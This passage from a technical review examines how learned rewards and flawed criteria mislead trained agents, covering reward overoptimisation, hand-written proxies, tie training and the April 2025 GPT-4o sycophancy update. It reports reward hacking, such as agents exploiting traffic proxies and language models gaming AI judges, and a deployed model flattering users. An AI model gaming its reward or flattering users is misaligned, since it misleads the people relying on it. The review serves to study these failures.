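In both comparisons, the reward that did better on the recordings was less accurate in the situations the trained agents reached. The differences are small, and the noise results average only three runs, but these differences fit the trained agents' poor behaviour. A designer could not use this check directly, because it requires the true reward.

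These experiments used small networks, but held-out accuracy is also a weak guide for language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive link, in a synthetic test, between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy tests often use answers that differ from those produced by the model being trained, so the measured accuracy may be misleading.

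### More comparisons or better ones

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study the problem, which they call reward confusion. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water is a sign of success. A reward for calm water predicts many rankings correctly, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

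The paper's method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of runs. It estimates which new run's place in the list would reveal most about the reward, and a judge then compares that run with a few others until its place is clear. If the run ranks below A, and A ranks below B, the method records that the run also ranks below B, without the judge comparing them.

IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks, but with only five training runs per method, most of its leads over ordinary reward learning could have been due to chance. In a test with 25 runs, it failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times. A gap this large would occur about 8% of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. In another test, the ordinary method needed about 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300. IMPEC may also be sensitive to judging errors, since one wrong answer can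 misplace a run in the ranking and so create several wrong comparisons.

In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues tried to correct the reward using the trained agents' own behaviour, but success stayed low. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten runs by the latest agent, added comparisons with the old recordings, and briefly retrained the reward and the agent. The new comparisons may have had little effect because there were so many old ones. Liu and colleagues' work supports this explanation, as they got better results when they gave older rounds less weight.

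Adding more data of the same kind does not always correct a misleading reward. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on comparisons in which irrelevant features tended to favour the better option, then tested it with that correlation reversed. It chose correctly about 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their article *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports that accuracy stayed at that level as the number of training comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000.

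Their theory explains when this happens for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose there is one relevant feature and one irrelevant one. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average amounts by which the preferred option leads in each. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ be the average squared difference in the relevant feature and $\Sigma_{cs}$ the average product of the two differences. If differences in reward are small, the fitted weight on the irrelevant feature is proportional to

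$$\mu_s-\frac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c.$$

The subtracted term is the part of the irrelevant feature's lead explained by its correlation with the relevant feature. If $\mu_c=0.5$, $\mu_s=0.4$, $\Sigma_{cc}=1$ and $\Sigma_{cs}=0.5$, 0.15 of that lead remains unexplained, and the irrelevant feature keeps a positive weight even with unlimited data.

The weight would be zero if $\mu_s$ were 0.25, as it is when the judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly and depend only on the relevant feature. A correlation therefore causes a lasting error only if the irrelevant feature also improves the prediction of the ranking, which can happen when a relevant feature is missing or enters the reward in the wrong form.

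### Training on equally good pairs

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in irrelevant features. The training data label one option in each tie as better at random. If $m$ is the learned difference in reward between the two, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-m})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{m}),$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. Both options have the same relevant features, so the fit can reduce $m$ only by giving less weight to the irrelevant ones.

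In the numerical example, suppose the average squared difference in the irrelevant feature is 1 in ordinary pairs and 3 in ties. If ties make up a quarter of the data, the weight on the irrelevant feature falls from 0.40 to 0.17, and the weight on the relevant feature rises from 0.80 to 0.91.

In the neural network experiment, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%. The researchers also trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using training data in which irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with quality. Ties raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 87% when that correlation was reversed, and its accuracy on ordinary cases remained 92%.

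Training on a tie changes nothing if the learned reward already treats the two options as equal. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore chose the ties whose options differed most in learned reward. In a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

A designer doesn't have to know which features are irrelevant, as long as those features vary among the ties. Finding pairs that really are equally good is difficult, though. In both studies the researchers controlled the relevant and irrelevant features, which is rarely possible with natural recordings. A tie can also be wrong if the judgment behind it is flawed. If two orchard runs have the same resilience score but only one group has enough to eat, calling them a tie would train the reward to ignore that difference.

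### Giving reasons and varying the setting

A judge can also say why one run is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Each comparison came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the test swapped the colours.

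Their method turns each recording and each reason into a list of numbers, $\phi$ and $\psi$, and separates out the part of the recording that points in the same direction as the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

Training requires the reward from this part to explain the judge's choice. The version that did best here also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the rest of the recording. The table shows how many pairs each reward ranked correctly after the colour swap, when the network had only camera images.

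| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| All four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| All four together, with reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Much of the improvement came before the researchers added reasons. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four together made colour a less reliable clue. This suggests that an easy first step for a designer is to record the same kind of behaviour in settings where incidental features differ.

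Adding comparisons helped less when they came without reasons. In a version of the pick-up task where the network received measurements instead of images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy after the swap from 57% to 69% without reasons and from 73% to 91% with them. With 1,000 comparisons, accuracy was 78% when a quarter of them had reasons and 60% when none did. However, a program with access to the true cause supplied these reasons. People may give incomplete reasons or be wrong about what influenced them.

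Unlabelled data from the new setting may also help. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task of choosing the odd one out among five foods. When four of the five always came from one category, such as fruit, an ordinary reward model appeared to learn "not fruit" and often did no better than chance on other categories. A method that also used unlabelled examples from those categories learned the correct rule.

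Hwang and colleagues also found that a reward's accuracy under changed conditions is a more useful test. In a separate group of robot tasks, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of the trained policies. They compared only four methods, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the result supports testing a reward on pairs in which the suspected clue favours the worse behaviour, instead of on more pairs like the training data.

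### Keeping agents close to the recordings

Another approach is to keep the flawed reward but discourage agents from behaviour that it scores unreliably. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish recorded states and actions from those of trained agents, then subtracted a penalty from the reward for behaviour that looked unlike the recordings. They tried four penalty strengths, and none helped. The classifier stayed fixed while the agents trained, and the agents found behaviour that exploited both the classifier and the learned reward.

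Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) had more success in *Correlated Proxies*. They studied rewards that correlate with the true reward under some base policy but stop doing so when agents optimise them. They proved that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies visit each state and action, using the chi-squared divergence. If $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the shares of time that the new and base policies spend in each situation, this is

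$$\chi^2=\sum_s\frac{\mu(s)^2}{\mu_0(s)}-1.$$

Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in a situation and the new policy spends 50%. If all other situations are grouped into one, the chi-squared divergence is about 24, while the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 1.6. The chi-squared penalty is therefore especially strong when agents spend much of their time in situations that the recordings barely cover.

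This penalty led to better true performance than the usual one in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in language model training. The results probably differ from those of Tien and colleagues partly because Laidlaw and colleagues based their classifier on a method that keeps updating it as the agents change.

The approach needs a reasonable base policy. The orchard recordings came from agents moving at random, so a strong penalty would keep new agents close to random behaviour. A designer would first need recordings of agents that harvest competently.

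### A possible case in the orchard

The same mechanism may have contributed to the overcautious orchard agents, though this is an inference that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did not test. In the random runs, the number of apples left on the tree probably correlated with the number eaten, so a fitted reward could treat a full tree as cooperative. That correlation would no longer hold once trained agents guarded the tree.

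However, the number of apples present is one of the four indicators in the resilience score, so credit for a full tree may reflect the criterion accurately. The overcautious agents' high resilience scores suggest criterion error. Under misidentification, the resilience score should fall as the learned reward rises. Any of the 27 configurations that predicted held-out rankings well but produced agents with low resilience would be a better candidate for misidentification.

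A designer could begin by measuring the correlation between apples left and apples eaten in both the 500 random runs and the trained agents' runs. If it was positive in the random runs but negative in the trained agents' runs, leaving more apples would no longer go with eating more, but the designer still wouldn't know whether the problem was in the score or the learned reward.

The designer could separate the two by scripting two runs with the same loss of apples. In one, the agents stay away from a full tree, and in the other, they eat steadily but always leave half the apples. The designer should score both against the reference curve used for the random runs, because comparing idle agents with their own undisturbed behaviour could hide how little they eat.

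| Higher resilience score | Higher learned reward | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Steady harvest | Idle agents | Reward misidentification |
| Idle agents | Idle agents | Criterion error |
| Steady harvest | Steady harvest | Neither in this pair; check the training |

If the first row applied, the designer could add runs by idle agents to the recordings, rank them by the same score, refit the reward and train again. If the agents then began to harvest, that would be good evidence that the original recordings had made a full tree look more valuable than it was under the score.

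## Experiments and cases in which the criterion is wrong

If the resilience score ranks idle agents above agents that harvest steadily, ranking more runs by it will bring the learned reward closer to the score, but not to cooperative value.

A run's score is $V+X$, where $V$ is its cooperative value and $X$ is the criterion error. Unlike noise, $X$ is the same every time the run is scored, so averaging repeated scores does not reduce it.

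### How much of a selected gain is real

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then gives the expected value of a run with score $u$:

$$E[V\mid V+X=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If the error varies as much as the value does, this is $u/2$, so half of any gain in score is real.

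If we take 500 runs, as in the orchard study, and pick the one with the highest score, its expected score is 4.29 and its expected value is 2.15, both measured in standard deviations of $V$. Picking the run with the highest value would give an expected value of 3.04. The criterion therefore overstates the gain by a factor of two, but selecting with it still achieves 71% of the gain possible with a perfect criterion. Under these assumptions, stronger selection always raises the expected value.

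### Rare, large errors

Suppose the error is zero in 999 of 1,000 runs, but a fault adds 10 to the score of the remaining run. The correlation between score and value is 0.95, which looks excellent.

| Runs selected by score | Average value |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.75 |

Nearly all the runs in the top thousandth are there because of the fault, so their average value is no higher than that of randomly picked runs. Value rises again in the last row only because the fault adds at most 10, so further selection has to pick the best of the faulty runs.

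An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such an error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, the average value of the selected runs falls back to the average of all runs as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected runs instead grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

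The usual safeguard in training language models is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the original's. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the score is heavy-tailed. Suppose the score has errors above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000 adds about 1.5 to its average score, at a divergence of about 0.013. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in a million adds the same 1.5, at a divergence of about 0.00003. As the errors get larger and rarer, the penalty therefore becomes negligible while the false gain stays the same.

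It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The study tested two chatbot reward models on up to 30,000 random or generated texts and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. One test on random text was ambiguous, and the study could not search all possible texts.

### Errors that grow during training

Even a moderate, systematic error in the criterion can mislead agents. Let $g$ be the share of time that the orchard agents leave the apples alone, and suppose value is $4g(1-g)$. Value peaks at $g=0.5$, because the orchard collapses if the agents show no restraint and nobody eats if they show complete restraint. If the criterion also gives credit of $4g$ for a full tree, the score is $8g-4g^2$, which rises until $g=1$, where value is 0.

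In recordings with $g$ between 0.1 and 0.4, score and value put every pair of runs in the same order, so the designer could not detect the error from those rankings. Training then moves the agents to the behaviour where the error is largest.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the criterion's error averages zero at every level of value but still ruins the selection. The criterion scores very good and very bad runs exactly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for runs within one standard deviation of the average. A score above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a near-average run as from an excellent one. They state that the average value of the selected runs approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. Working through the example gives 1 instead, but their point stands, because the average value levels off while the score keeps rising.

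Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied such dependence more generally. If value and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the real share of a large gain is

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

When $a=b$, this is one half for any covariance, unless the error exactly cancels the value. Dependence alone therefore doesn't cause a downturn in the normal case.

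When tails are heavy, selecting runs by score can drive their value towards its minimum. This happens in one example where large errors tend to occur in runs of low value. With one choice of parameters, runs scoring above 20 have an average value of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for all runs.

### Hand-written proxies

In experiments, researchers can compare an imperfect measure, called a proxy, with a true objective they have defined themselves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

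For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. For four of them, it fell suddenly at a particular network size. One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed, although the true objective included short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway smoothly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this failure.

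Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training on one proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

These results depend on which objective counts as true, since a criterion can only be wrong relative to some view of value. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" objective was the expected cost of treatment, so the agents that failed had reduced the risk but used more insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues also used glucose control but took nearly the opposite view, with health as the true objective and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

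### Learned rewards and a larger reference model

Gao and colleagues measured the downturn more precisely. They replaced human judges with a reward model of six billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 noise-free comparisons from the gold model. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

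The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score was close to

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. The researchers chose that formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

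Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same reward model moved the peak very little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

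A replication from September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The paper's theory also suggests that the KL divergence at which to stop optimising should grow with $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the KL divergence by about 2.3, roughly the same increase as making $n$ ten times larger in best-of-$n$.

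These two studies concern a different error from the one in Pan and colleagues' work. The gold model both supplied the rankings and defined success, so the criterion was correct by construction and only the learned reward was wrong, which is why more comparisons helped. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between the labels and what people want would be another source of failure, which their experiment leaves out.

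### Recent tests with flawed judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a judge whose errors were in the criterion itself. They trained language models on medical and science questions, with rewards from a cheap AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one graded answers to a separate set of questions.

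For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge may also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for all three model sizes.

| Questions | Parameters | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
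|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Every model's score fell, but the losses did not follow model size. The model with 4 billion parameters lost the most points in both subjects, so Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks do more damage is not a general rule.

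Sometimes performance does not improve even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compared three early checkpoints of a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

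*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four patterns as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy can produce any of them, depending on how its error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. The scoring fault in the earlier table, for example, produced a rise, a collapse and a partial recovery. A designer can't assume that optimisation will bring early improvement, or that early improvement will continue.

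### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues require a reasonable proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. Such a proxy is "hackable" if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that were useless from the start and doesn't count merely mediocre results as failures.

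An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) fits the definition well. Its three possible outputs of a language model could equally be three ways of behaving in the orchard: harvesting steadily, harvesting greedily and guarding a full tree. The base policy almost never guards the tree. Its average value is 0.743, and the score and the value have a correlation of 0.88 across its behaviour, even though guarding the tree has the highest score and the lowest value.

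Their chi-squared penalty follows from a lower limit on how a policy's true reward compares with the base policy's. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a policy's gains over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. With $\chi^2$ the chi-squared divergence between the situations the two policies visit, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

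$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The table applies this to a policy that always behaves in one of the three ways.

| Behaviour | Share under base policy | Score | Value | Guaranteed change in value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harvest | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 | at least +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Greedy harvest | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 | at least −0.27 | −0.14 |
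| Guarding the tree | 2% | **0.64** | 0.4 | at least −0.37 | −0.34 |

Guarding the tree scores only slightly higher than steady harvesting, but its divergence is 49, compared with about 1 for steady harvesting. A designer who maximises the guaranteed change would therefore choose the steady harvest over the other two. But calculating the guarantee requires $r$, and so some knowledge of the true reward under the base policy.

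The next table gives their experimental results for this penalty and for the usual KL penalty on actions. Higher numbers are better in every row, and the first and third rows are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
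| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every proxy made the agents worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the agents achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. The usual penalty didn't help in the glucose task because small changes in each insulin dose can add up to very different glucose levels. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

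The choice of base policy also affects whether a proxy qualifies. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for average speed in the merging task, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive one under a model of human driving. The first study measured correlation over whole runs and the second over single steps, but a correlation found under one kind of behaviour may still not hold under another.

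### The case for imperfect criteria

Every criterion available to a designer is imperfect, so showing that one is imperfect is not a reason to abandon it. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no decline in true reward. Even a criterion that eventually fails may produce real gains if the designer limits how strongly agents optimise it.

The best-of-$n$ formula from Gao and colleagues suggests that the stopping point need not be exact. Stopping at either half or one and a half times the distance $d$ to the peak gives 75% of the peak gain, and the gain disappears only at twice the distance. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, choosing the best of about six would give three quarters of the gain, and losing all of it would take the best of about five million. This reasoning fails for the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw, so a designer still needs to check occasionally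 on something the agents aren't trained on. In the orchard, this could be the harvest at regular points during training.

Combining several criteria can also help. If each criterion has an independent normal error with the same variance as value, averaging $k$ of them raises the share of a gain that is real from one half to $k/(k+1)$, or 80% with four. Criteria that share an error don't give this benefit. For example, four indicators that all improve when agents leave the tree alone would still favour idle agents.

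Yang and colleagues varied the criteria instead of averaging them, dropping a random 30% or 50% of the list at each training step so that agents could not rely on satisfying any one criterion. For the largest model on science questions, dropping half the list raised the score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. They also tried dropping similar criteria as a group. If three versions of the same requirement each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear 12.5% of the time when dropped independently and 50% of the time when dropped as a group.

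Designers can also rank the agents' new behaviour and refit the reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small language models and a larger gold model as the judge. The gap between learned reward and gold score shrank but never closed, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving older rounds less weight, so the best balance may depend on the task. Neither result supports discarding the old comparisons.

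The diminishing gains fit a prediction by Gao and colleagues that, for the same total distance, $k$ rounds add an amount proportional to $\log k$. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. However, the judge in these experiments was correct by definition. With overcautious orchard agents, re-ranking would help only if the judge noticed that none of the agents were eating.

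### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

These problems also occur outside experiments. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

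OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Adding a criterion can therefore make the combined reward worse. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

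The tests before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so part of the evidence for the update shared a weakness with the new training signal. The orchard study has a similar problem when it uses the resilience score both to rank runs and to measure success.

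OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

In this case, a widely used criterion contributed to behaviour its designers didn't want, and the user data was favourable, so it didn't prevent the problem. The case shows that such failures are possible, but not how often user ratings cause them, because updates that went well don't get a comparable investigation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To measure the ratings' contribution, the company would have to train the same model with and without them and compare how much each version flatters its users.

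## Studies of people and language models as judges of cooperation

Replacing a formula with human judges can introduce criterion error as well as remove it. For example, the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to ChatGPT's flattery were human judgments. People who take part in a joint behaviour know what it is like to live with, but they also care about their own earnings.

### Voting on how to share

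The best results for human judges come from an investment game in which players voted on the rules. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. If the rule divides the fund equally, the game is a social dilemma, because a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed.

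In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to find the rule that would win the most votes. New groups then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use in a final paid stage. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference, whereas raters sometimes can under the Borda count.

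| Rival rule | Voters | Share who chose the trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The referees were former players with about an hour of training, who earned £2 for each vote they won. The trained rule's closest rival paid people according to the fraction of their coins they gave. The trained rule was similar, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When starting amounts were most unequal, the trained rule won only 47.4% of votes against this rival, which was not reliably different from 50%.

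### What the votes measured

These results show that people's votes can lead to a popular rule, but the network never trained on live votes. It trained on simulated players that imitated earlier participants and voted by a formula. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are a player's payouts under rules A and B, each divided by the player's starting coins per round and summed over the game, the formula is

$$P(\text{vote for A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4(p_A-p_B)}}.$$

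Suppose rule A pays a player 2 coins more than rule B over the whole game. A player who starts each round with 2 coins has an 80% chance of voting for A, while one who starts with 10 has a 57% chance. The formula therefore gives a coin more weight when the player is poorer.

Koster and colleagues chose this formula because relative payout best predicted votes in their pilot games. According to the study's preprint, models of the votes fitted less well when they included inequality or other players' payouts. The votes therefore seem to have depended mainly on what each voter received, which would make the group's criterion a sum of largely self-interested judgments.

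Such a criterion can neglect a minority. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mostly the three poorer players, who outnumbered the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and the rule lost the vote. The majority had a reason to reject the rule because it needed the richer player's coins. A majority would have no such reason to protect a slow harvester whom it could shut out of the orchard without losing anything.

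Simulated elections between many pairs of sharing rules produced no circular majorities, though the voters were not real people and the rules all came from one family.

### A set objective and a more popular rule

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a game closer to the orchard. A manager divided units from a common pool among four players, who kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could hold at most 200 units and could not recover once empty. The manager was again a neural network trained on simulated players, but its training used a fixed objective, the total that all players kept over the game, instead of votes.

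In tests with people, players under this manager kept about 150% more than under the best of three hand-written rules. That rule gave each player an amount proportional to what the player had last returned. The trained manager's results were also more equal, although equality was not part of its objective. Under the proportional rule, a player who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, so no game reached round 40 with all four players still active. The trained manager also stopped giving to players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds.

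The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the network. With $R$ units in the pool, it gave a weight of

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

to equal shares and the remaining weight to proportional ones. Equal shares get a weight of 32% when the pool holds 190 units, but only 0.2% when it holds 150. The rule is therefore generous to everyone only when the pool is nearly full.

In a later comparison with 80 groups for each manager, a retrained network produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, but more inequality. Players preferred the simple rule, which they rated as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. Ranking the two managers by total earnings would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by players' preferences.

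The instructions may explain part of this difference. Players under the simple rule read how it worked, but those under the network read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Giving both groups the same vague description would show how much of the preference came from the managers' behaviour. Similarly, a judge of the orchard recordings who has read what the agents are trying to do may rank them differently from one who has only watched them.

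### Good scores with an unpopular partner

The common-pool game mixes efficiency with fairness, so players had a reason to reject the rule with the highest total. In the card game Hanabi, the whole team shares one score, so nobody can gain by hurting a partner. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to build five piles in order. The maximum score is 25 points.

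Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two artificial partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, and Other-Play had learned by reinforcement learning to work with unfamiliar partners. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a study this small could have missed a modest difference. But the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player.

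Experienced players rated Other-Play lower than novices did, by about 0.75 standard deviations on whether the team was playing well and by more than one standard deviation on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, even though their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

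These ratings could reflect criterion error, since the players preferred a partner with whom they scored lower, but the players may also have noticed something that a score from three games does not capture. Some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell a partner to discard the fifth card, which a person cannot guess without long observation. A partner whose signals are hard to read may be a liability when the task changes, and experienced players are better able to recognise this.

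*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight artificial partners with 241 people, each of whom played with two. Some learned agents that avoid private conventions were among the best liked. Score still only weakly predicted how people rated the teamwork. The correlation was 0.35 with all eight partners and 0.20 without the one that moved at random, so score accounted for about 12% and 4% of the variation in ratings.

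Obvious blunders may matter more. The researchers estimated that if a partner discarded known playable cards one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating would fall by 9 points on a scale from 0 to 35. This goes beyond their data, because in games between artificial agents, only the random agent made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time. The study also had only eight partners, which differed in many other ways, so it cannot show which difference caused the low ratings.

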